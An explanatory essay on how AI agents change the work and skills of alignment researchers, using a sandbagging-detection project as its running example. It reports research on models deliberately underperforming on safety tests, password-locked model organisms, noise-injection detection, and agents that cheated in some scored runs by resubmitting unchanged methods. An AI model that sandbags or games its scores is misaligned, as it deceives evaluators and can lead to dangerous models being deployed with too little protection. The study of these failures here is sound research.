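# How AI coding and research assistants change the skills alignment researchers need

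## What alignment researchers do and which steps AI systems can now take over

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they don't. Part of it is theory, and much of the rest is experimental. Researchers train and question language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude), measure how the models behave, and publish what they find. These experiments involve a lot of programming. Since 2024, alignment researchers have handed more and more of that programming, and the related reading and drafting, to AI systems. How this changes the skills researchers need now matters in practice to the people who train, hire and fund them, and to anyone hoping to join them.

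### One project, from question to paper

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model scores lower on a safety test than it could. This is called sandbagging, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) defines as a model concealing its true capabilities. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a score that is too low can lead them to deploy a dangerous model with too little protection. Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), point out that clumsy training could have the same effect without any intent on the model's part. For instance, a failed attempt to remove a dangerous ability might only hide it.

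A researcher who suspects that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, has to turn that suspicion into a research question about either elicitation or detection. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, whatever was holding it back. Detection means finding out whether the model was sandbagging, and a detector can err by missing a sandbagging model or by flagging an honest one. A company that only wants a score it can trust may be content with elicitation, but it needs detection if it wants to know whether its training has produced a deceptive model. Before 2024, choosing between the two took knowledge of the field and a sense of whose decisions the answer would change. People tended to acquire both slowly, by working with someone who already had them.

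If the researcher settles on detection, some of the relevant reading comes from clinical psychologists, who test whether a patient's symptoms are genuine. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies their method to language models. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of about 4. Someone who gets 12 right is three standard deviations below chance, most likely because they know the answers and are avoiding them. The small models in that paper didn't behave this way. When told to do badly, they drifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes another method, which adds random noise to a model's weights (the numbers set by training). The noise makes an honest model steadily worse but can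 improve a sandbagging model's performance, probably by disrupting whatever was suppressing its answers. This kind of reading required patience and some sense of which results would hold up on a different model.

Researchers need to test any such method on models they already know the truth about, so they build those models. Taylor and colleagues used password-locking, which means they trained a model to do badly unless a password appeared in the prompt. The password restores the model's full ability, which shows that the model had it all along. They counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on some test by at least 10 percentage points. They also included honest models, because a detector that flags every model would catch every sandbagger but be useless. In the first phase of their main experiment, the team hunting for sandbaggers flagged all three honest models.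 This work required skill in experimental design, specifically in choosing controls and deciding beforehand what result would count as failure.

The next step is writing the code. The sandbagging test needs programs that train the password-locked models, put the questions to every model, and read and score the answers. These programs can produce wrong results without raising an error. If the scoring script misreads answers that a model wraps in an extra sentence, that model's score drops and it appears to be sandbagging. Verification means checking whether code, an analysis or a summary is correct, which for code takes more than confirming that it runs without errors. In 2023, the person who verified the code had usually also written it.

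Running the experiment took different skills. Jobs crash overnight, rented GPUs (the chips that train models) cost money by the hour, and somebody has to decide which planned runs to drop when the budget is half gone. Taylor and colleagues deliberately limited their detection team to 160 person-hours for one phase and 80 for the next, because real evaluators also have deadlines.

Analysis requires statistics and a habit of doubting results. Suppose that training on one correct worked example raises a model's score from 40% to 55%. The model may have been sandbagging, or it may have been honest and just learned how to format its answers. Taylor and colleagues found that training raised the scores of some honest models too. A good analyst thinks of the mundane explanation early and knows which extra run would rule it out. The last step, the write-up, requires clear prose and claims no stronger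 than the runs support.

People in the field often divide the skills alignment research needs into engineering skill and research judgment. Engineering skill is the ability to build, debug and run the software and training systems that experiments need. Research judgment, or research taste, is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments, interpreting results and knowing when to stop. Writing a scoring script is mostly engineering, and choosing to study detection rather than elicitation is mostly judgment. Noticing that a suspicious dip in scores comes from the script takes both.

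### Whom the field wanted in 2024

Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reports on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. MATS, a large fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, conducted them in the winter and spring of 2024, when AI assistants still mostly helped by answering one message at a time. The report is still useful as a record of that period, though MATS conducted new interviews in 2026.

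One classification divides alignment researchers into Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and open up new lines of research. Iterators are strong experimentalists who run quick experiments and use each result to decide what to try next. Amplifiers understand the science but contribute most as managers and communicators who speed up other people's research. In a project on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, a Connector might have raised the concern, an Iterator would run the experiment, and an Amplifier would keep a team of six Iterators from duplicating each other's work.

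Nearly everyone wanted Iterators. The safety teams at the large AI companies had backlogs of experiments for them to run, and required very strong software skills for almost every role. Small organisations wanted Iterators too, while those of 10 to 30 people put Amplifiers first. Few wanted another Connector, though this surely depends partly on who answered, since a small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's idea and has little need for a second founder. Kidd also says that when two applicants had the same score on a timed coding test, the faster one was the stronger Iterator.

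The interviewees' predictions about future needs differed. About 18 months later, Kidd said on the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting Amplifiers was the easy win field-builders were missing.

### Assistants and agents

In 2024, AI help typically came from an AI assistant, a language model that a researcher consults or asks for code and text, one reply at a time. The researcher pastes in an error message, reads the suggested fix, tries it and returns with the result. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, running code and using tools. Because it runs the program, it gets the error message directly, and it may try thirty fixes before anyone looks. Assistants and agents can use the same model but differ in the software around it and in how long a person leaves it alone. Delegation means giving a piece of research work to an agent and taking responsibility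 for the result. It works best with a specification, a statement of the task exact enough that someone can judge the result right or wrong.

The move from assistants to agents is still under way, even at the companies that build them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating AI's role in research at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that people still directed the work in autumn 2026. Much of the speed-up came from people using models as research assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Some plans for alignment go further,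 such as the one described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), in which each generation of agents helps people align the next and people hand over more of the research each time.

### The same steps in late 2026

Most of the evidence on how far an agent could take the sandbagging project comes from related work in machine learning, and only a small part comes from alignment research itself. There are few stage-by-stage measurements of what assistants did in 2024, so the account of that year is less precise.

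In 2024, an assistant could list twenty research questions about sandbagging on request, but the researcher had to find the one worth pursuing. Agents can now pick a question and act on it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta paper dated 30 October 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues told an agent to build a benchmark (a standard test) for AI research agents. A benchmark is not much use if good models already pass it. When the agent chose the subject, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the finished benchmark. When a person stated in one sentence what to measure, Opus 5 scored 83.1 on one benchmark and 90.7 on another. The 98 is weak evidence because that benchmark was built in a single run by one model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and covered a different subject from the other two.

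In 2024, AI assistants could summarise a paper that the researcher had already found, but they were notorious for inventing references. Agents now search for the papers themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one of them about the personas that language models adopt. Each question went to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results in August 2026. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews, but the agents' papers cited far fewer references than the human ones, 36 against 69 and 16 against 52.

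How well AI systems design experiments seems to depend heavily on whether a person has already defined what counts as success. Li and colleagues also tried giving detailed human direction on what to measure and how to build the benchmark, along with a hand-picked set of sources. This lowered Opus 5's scores to 65.9 and 84.4 on the same two subjects. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post of 20 November by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers a task very close to the sandbagging test, in which METR asked models to design new evaluations outright. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review.

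Agents look much stronger when people have already defined the target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied alignment research itself. People chose ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, and the benchmarks for measuring them, and agents devised training methods to reduce them. On all seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues more or less concede that the comparison favors the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours for a single proposal and no chance to revise it, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

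Coding is the step with the longest record of measurements. METR records how long human experts need for each of many tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length, and uses the curve to estimate the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) put GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. That is enough to write a function, which a researcher in 2024 would then fit into a program. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR distrusts its estimates above 16 hours, which is understandable given that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set took eight hours or longer. The November update adds longer tasks.

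In 2024, researchers launched training jobs themselves, and the assistant at most explained why one had failed. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the surrounding software, which people had to patch. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, the agent found the cause. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question on this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents used their resources poorly. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent and with papers that fell short of the agents' own standards.

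For analysis, an assistant in 2024 could suggest a statistical test and write the code for a plot. The agents of August 2026 also drew the conclusions, and the graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 4 for quality. One agent tried a handful of signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. In the sandbagging project, that would be like trying three prompts, seeing no change, and declaring the model honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked anything. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and excluded those runs.

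AI systems have gone from polishing paragraphs to writing whole papers. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 had three manuscripts under review at a conference workshop, and one met the standard for acceptance. The two agent-written papers of August 2026 were held to the higher standard of a leading conference and scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. Both exceeded the nine-page limit, and the agents' paper on personas had no figures in its main text, while the researchers' own paper had 15. Both papers had already been improved after Kirgis and colleagues returned the first versions because they couldn't understand the prose. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults, and the team plans further runs with newer models, including Opus 5.

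## How much research work has moved to AI systems

There are at least four ways to measure how much research AI systems now do: the share of code that AI writes, the share of tasks that it leads, the time it saves on a task, and the speed of research as a whole. These measures can differ within a single project. Suppose an agent writes the whole scoring script for the sandbagging test from a two-line request, and the researcher then spends a day finding out why it misreads some answers. AI wrote all of the code and arguably led the task, but it saved no time if the researcher could have written the script by hand in a day. And if the project spent that week waiting for GPUs, the paper would have come out on the same date without the agent.

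Most of the public figures come from AI companies, which choose what to count and when to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". The most important evidence here is the share of Anthropic's merged code written by AI, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, and OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern. No outsider has checked any of the three, and they all describe AI development in general, of which alignment research is only a part.

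### Code written by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Merging means adding a change to the shared code that a company's systems run on. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The count covers lines that went into production and that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because the records have gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

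Anthropic's leaders have also put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. That broader count is probably closer to what an alignment researcher writes, since a script that scores one experiment may never be merged. But Anthropic explains much less about how it reached the higher number, and an earlier version of the claim met with doubt. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, articles reported him as saying this had happened at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, concluded that it probably hadn't.

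The share of code that AI writes also varies a lot among programmers. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%, while Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said AI wrote all of his code. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so its figures are a poor guide to how much other programmers use AI. For comparison, Fortune cited a study in the journal *Science*, which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of American Python functions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

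The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If an agent writes 400 lines for a job that a careful person would do in 50, output by this measure rises eightfold even though no more work gets done.

### Tasks led by AI

The share of tasks that AI leads is much smaller. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced the R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the scale has six levels, from AL0, where a person works without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. The two that matter most at present are AL3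 and AL4. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, where a person directs the work closely. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

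Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate how much of the work Claude had done. The 26% figure could still be right, and human raters would probably disagree about many of the cases too. The rise since February is also hard to interpret, because a task moves from AL3 to AL4 when the researcher stops directing each step and only supervises. That can happen because the model improved or because the researcher came to trust it more. Older data from Anthropic suggest that the two can happen together. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Around that time, most employees in an Anthropic staff survey still said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

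In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition covers only tasks that somebody has already specified, whereas a human intern often gets a vague task and has to work out what the supervisor wants.

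OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them, excluding cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from a rescue. Still, a typical success on work lasting about a day, well short of the "few days" in the definition, involved steering by a researcher.

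By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. This figure measures running time, so it includes time agents spent on approaches that failed. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

### Time saved on a task

Companies can easily offer impressive examples of time saved. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours, where a person would have needed two to three days. In April 2026, Claude also shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But nobody was going to spend four years on those fixes, so it makes little sense to say that Claude saved that much time.

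A better test gives people comparable tasks with and without AI and times them. METR did this in a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 developers with years of experience on large open-source projects, who supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. This prevented developers from saving the easy tasks for AI, which would have made the tools look better than they were. When developers could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

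Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterward, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) describes this slowdown as notable but hard to generalise, because the sample was small and the tasks varied. It also reviews several controlled experiments in which AI made people faster, and months-long field experiments in which developers with AI completed more tasks, with the largest gains among the less experienced. These results are compatible with the slowdown because METR's developers knew their projects extremely well, so an AI system could tell them little they didn't already know and could still make many mistakes.

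METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The trial didn't require a particular model. Developers used the newer tools of the time, and some ran several agents at once. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

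METR explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) why it didn't trust these numbers. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, even for pay. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. These were presumably the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so leaving them out would make AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Task times were also hard to measure when a developer had three agents working on three tasks at once. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its experiment couldn't measure how much.

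The 2025 slowdown can't describe work in late 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model commonly used in the first trial, could complete software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, according to Anthropic. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours, and stronger models have been released since. Developers in early 2025 also worked mostly with assistants, whereas many researchers now delegate work to agents.

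The gap between the developers' estimates and METR's measurements is harder to dismiss as out of date, because it concerns how people judge their own time. Most claims about the speed-up from newer models rely on the same kind of judgment. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic cites METR's research and expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated in the same proportion as METR's developers, the real multiple would be about 2.7. This calculation gives some idea of how far off a sincere estimate could be, though there's no strong reason to expect the same proportion with different people and much better tools.

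Smaller surveys deserve even less weight. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a survey of 16 staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Anthropic's summary also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Where engineers' effort went

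Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, asking whether AI had led them to spend more or less time on each of six activities. The first round had 158 eligible respondents and the second had 101, with 95 people answering both. In the second round, 82% reported spending less time writing code and 2% reported spending more.

Vella and Blincoe tested whether the balance of work had changed by grouping designing, writing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. Respondents rated the time they spent from 1 (much less than without AI) to 5 (much more). Verification scored 0.26 points higher than creation in the first round and 0.53 points higher in the second. That increase was statistically significant, although no single activity changed significantly.

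The average for verification in the second round was 2.92, still slightly below "about the same", so engineers did not, on average, report spending more time on checking. They reported that AI saved them a lot of time on writing code and hardly any on checking it.

Some of the effort may have gone into work that doesn't fit any of the six activities. Vella and Blincoe call it supervisory engineering work, which means telling the AI what to do, judging its output, and correcting it. An engineer who reads a suggestion and rejects it has checked some code, but may not count that as "testing" or "code review" on a questionnaire. This explanation is plausible, though it rests mostly on the engineers' written comments. There is similar evidence from logged behaviour. Xu and colleagues, whom Vella and Blincoe cite, compared open-source projects before and after GitHub Copilot (an early coding assistant)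 became available. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code afterwards and wrote 19% less original code.

In both rounds, 84% of the engineers said that AI had improved their productivity. Over the same six months, the share who said AI had worsened their mental effort, their concentration or the speed of feedback on their work rose from 14% to 27%. The sample included only people still using AI, so the study missed those who had tried it and given up. Engineers who now delegate to agents probably do more of the directing and judging, but the study can't show this because it ended in April 2025 and mostly describes assistants rather than agents.

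### The speed of research as a whole

Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was slowing it down. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but notes that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. It doesn't expect overall progress to grow as fast as its measures of agent use. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck because there is much more code to read.

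METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the closest thing to an outside estimate of AI's overall effect on research. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR still thought that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions by saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too.

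The doubling can't be compared directly with a fourfold gain in output or eight times as many lines of code, because the baselines differ. METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, when its researchers already had coding agents, while the baseline in the staff poll was a world with no AI.

### What the figures say about alignment teams

None of these figures separates alignment researchers from their colleagues. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Anthropic's figures on computing power come closest to a breakdown. According to Raj, safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research and development in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the portion driven by AI. The higher share may mean that safety teams rely on agents more than other teams do, or that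 a few large automated safety projects were running that week. Anthropic also warns that safety research can take a lot of staff time without using much computing power.

Agents probably write most of the code for alignment researchers at these two companies, since those researchers presumably have much the same tools as everyone else there. It is less clear how much time this saves them. The developers in METR's trials worked on large, old codebases that they knew well. Alignment researchers more often need a few hundred new lines for one experiment. The engineers Vella and Blincoe studied valued AI most for this kind of work, where it gave them quick starts and wrote repetitive code. AI may therefore save alignment researchers more time than it saved METR's developers. But a scoring script, unlike a popular open-source project, has no users who complain when it breaks, so a careful researcher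 has to spend some of the saved time checking it.

The companies' figures are an even poorer guide to alignment research elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of model time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A non-profit with six researchers would need about $900,000 a year to match that over 250 working days. Researchers outside the companies also have to wait until models are released, while company staff can use them months earlier.

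In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-powered agents researched whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys, so it's hard to say how many weeks of human alignment research those 800 hours replaced.

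## Deciding what to delegate and specifying the task

Researchers first have to decide whether an experiment is worth delegating to an agent. If they run it themselves, they can leave much of the plan unwritten and add a control if they notice halfway through that it's missing. If they delegate it, they have to think of the control beforehand or hope that the agent does, because by the next morning the agent may have finished forty runs without it.

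### What people hand over and what they keep

Anthropic (2025) gives the fullest account of how people choose what to delegate. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August. The study is mostly about software development. Its only finding specific to alignment researchers is a minor one, that the Alignment & Safety team used Claude Code for visual interfaces slightly more than other teams did, often to display data.

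Staff who answered Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier as they remembered it. Yet most said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Most worked alongside Claude and checked its output, especially when the stakes were high. The 20% figure is vague, though, because the questionnaire offered five bands of 20 percentage points each and didn't define "fully delegate". Two engineers with identical habits could have picked different bands if only one of them thought that a quick read of the code still counted as full delegation.

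In the interviews, people said they delegated tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring. One recommended Claude for anything "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They also handed over simple jobs in areas they knew little about, such as managing Linux machines. One person didn't use Claude for jobs of under ten minutes. Respondents said that 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves.

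These criteria mostly carry over to alignment research, but whether a researcher's code is "low stakes" depends on which conclusions rest on it, even if it is only used briefly. One interviewee sent throwaway research code straight to Claude, which makes sense for code that no customer will ever use. The scoring script in the sandbagging project is also throwaway code, since it runs for one paper and nobody will maintain it, but if it misreads the answers, the paper is wrong.

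Anthropic's staff kept high-level thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that called for "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. They said this boundary was moving. Between February and August 2025, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use, and the longest chain of actions that Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21 on average. The design and planning figure is a share of use, so it doesn't measure the total amount of planning people handed over. Some staff also worried that by delegating they would lose the skills they needed to check Claude's work.

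The sample probably leans towards people with strong feelings about Claude. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting in internal chat channels and 64 by messaging 207 people directly, then interviewed the first 53 who responded. The questionnaire first asked for the respondent's name, which probably discouraged employees from criticizing the company's product. The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the 0–20% figure is surely out of date. The criteria have probably aged better, because work doesn't automatically become easier to check when a model gets better at producing it.

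### The parts of a research specification

People often confuse specifying a task with wording a prompt. A specification lets someone judge whether the result is right or wrong, while prompt wording is the choice of phrasing, examples and order that gets a good response from a particular model. The best wording may change with the next model, but a good specification would work about as well for a human contractor. Specification also differs from project management, which settles who does what, by when and with what money. A team can finish on time and under budget but still have run an experiment whose results could never have counted against its hypothesis.

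The specification for an experiment has to state the hypothesis, the data and their limits, the metric, the baselines and controls, and the result that would count against the hypothesis. Because an agent works for hours by itself, the specification also has to cover what the agent may use and change, when it must stop and ask, and what it must log, most of which a human colleague would know without being told or would ask about.

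Suppose the researcher in the sandbagging project wants to try noise injection, which can raise a sandbagging model's score. They tell the agent, "Use noise injection to find out whether the new model is sandbagging on the biology test." The agent adds noise at twenty strengths and asks the model 200 questions at each. At one strength, the score rises from 41% to 47%. The agent reports that the model is probably sandbagging and includes a plot.

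The agent has done what the researcher asked, but the result is close to worthless. A score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a 6-point rise could easily appear by chance in one of twenty attempts. The agent tested no honest models, so nobody knows whether noise sometimes raises their scores too. It tested no known sandbaggers either, so the researcher would have learned very little even if the scores had stayed flat. If the noise stopped the model from adding an extra sentence to its answers, the scoring script would also have counted more of them as correct.

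A better specification starts with models whose status the researcher already knows, and leaves the new model for later.

| Part | What the researcher writes | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Weak noise raises the scores of models trained to underperform, and doesn't raise those of honest models. | A verdict on the new model before anyone knows whether the method works |
| Data and their limits | Use the 500 biology questions, eight password-locked models and eight honest models with the same amount of training. Password-locking only imitates sandbagging, so claim nothing about models that came to sandbag in other ways. | Mistaking an effect of extra training for sandbagging; claims that the data can't support |
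| Metric | Measure the rise in the percentage of correct answers over the score without noise, averaged over ten random draws of the noise. Count unreadable replies separately. | One lucky draw; a rise that comes from the format of the answers |
| Baselines and controls | Choose the noise strength and the cut-off on four models of each kind, then test once on the other eight. Also try simply telling each model to do its best. | Reporting the best of twenty strengths; an elaborate method that does no better than asking |
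| Result against the hypothesis | The method fails if it flags any of the four honest test models or misses more than one of the four sandbaggers. | Counting any rise as a success |
| Permissions | Spend up to $500 on two GPUs. Don't edit the questions or the scoring script, and don't send the questions to outside services. | Improving the result by changing the test; leaking questions about dangerous biology |
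| When to stop and ask | Stop if the password raises a locked model's score by less than 10 points, or if more than 2% of replies are unreadable. | Days of runs on models that aren't sandbaggers, or with broken scoring |
| Log | Keep every run, including failed ones, with its noise strength, random seed, code version and raw replies. | A report that covers only the runs that worked |

The line about failure takes the most thought. A method that flagged models at random would pass this test less than 3% of the time, whatever proportion it flagged, so a pass would be evidence that the method does better than chance. But a detector that catches 80% of sandbaggers and never flags an honest model would still fail almost one time in five, because it would miss two or more of the four. The researcher could use more models, which costs money, or allow more misses, which makes a pass less convincing.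 Either choice is defensible if they make it before seeing the results.

Writing all this might take an hour or two, and it isn't always worth it. A researcher who just wants to see how noise affects a model can give the agent a budget, ask it to log everything, and look at the plots. If there are twenty plots, they shouldn't report the most exciting one as a finding, because they chose it after seeing all the results.

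### Supplying context

Even a careful specification leaves out most of what the researcher knows about the project. One of Anthropic's interviewees called this the cold start problem and thought it was probably the biggest obstacle to using Claude more. They knew a great deal about how their team's code worked that Claude didn't, and explaining it could take longer than doing the job. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a similar finding by Kumar and colleagues, who watched 19 developers use Cursor. Some developers gave the agent a whole task, while others split it up and delegated the parts. The main barrier was the agent's lack of tacit knowledge, which is what people know but haven't written down.

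Researchers can write some of this down once and reuse it. In 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team (which studies what happens inside models), put together a folder for people applying to work with him through MATS. It contained key papers, tutorials and his own blog posts, along with the documentation and source code of the field's main software libraries. He advised applicants to give Gemini 2.5 Pro the most important file by default, which was 600,000 tokens long, or about 450,000 words. Someone new to the field couldn't have made this selection because they wouldn't have known which papers mattered.

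A folder like this covers the field's knowledge, but the researcher still has to add facts that only the team knows. In the sandbagging project, reviewers may have disputed the answers to 30 of the biology questions, or two of the honest models may have come from a training run that crashed and restarted. Either could produce a strange result that an agent without this information would explain wrongly.

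Meta's agent built harder benchmarks when humans gave it detailed directions, which is some evidence that specifying a task in detail is worth the extra effort. But Li and colleagues supplied the directions together with hand-picked sources, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from each.

### Whether experienced people delegate differently

If specifying tasks is a skill, more experienced people should be better at it. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened after Cursor released a coding agent in November 2024. His data covered 1,000 organisations and 86,665 developers, according to the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Developers with 6.6 more years of experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's code about 6% more often. With autocomplete, an older kind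 of tool that suggests code as the programmer types, less experienced developers accepted more. Experience therefore seems to matter differently when people have to describe a whole task.

The experienced developers also planned slightly more. The same 6.6 years made them 1.6 percentage points more likely to send the agent a planning message before asking for code. People who planned first also accepted more of the agent's code. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership takes these findings as a sign that experienced developers give clearer instructions. Schulz (2025), in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary on Cursor's own blog, also considers other explanations: experienced developers may be more confident in judging the agent's code, or they may work on tasks with clearer boundaries.

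Acceptance rate is also a questionable measure of how well people specify tasks. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, but they may have been less able to see what was wrong with it.

Sarkar found a larger effect on output. Organisations that already used Cursor merged 39% more code changes after the agent became the default, relative to organisations that weren't using it, and they didn't reverse significantly more of those changes. But the comparison involved only 24 organisations with access and 8 without. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a study by He and colleagues, which found that projects adopting Cursor sped up for about two months and then returned to their old pace, while their code stayed more complex. Even if the 39% figure is right, it measures the effect of having an agent and is little evidence of how well people specified what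 they wanted from it.

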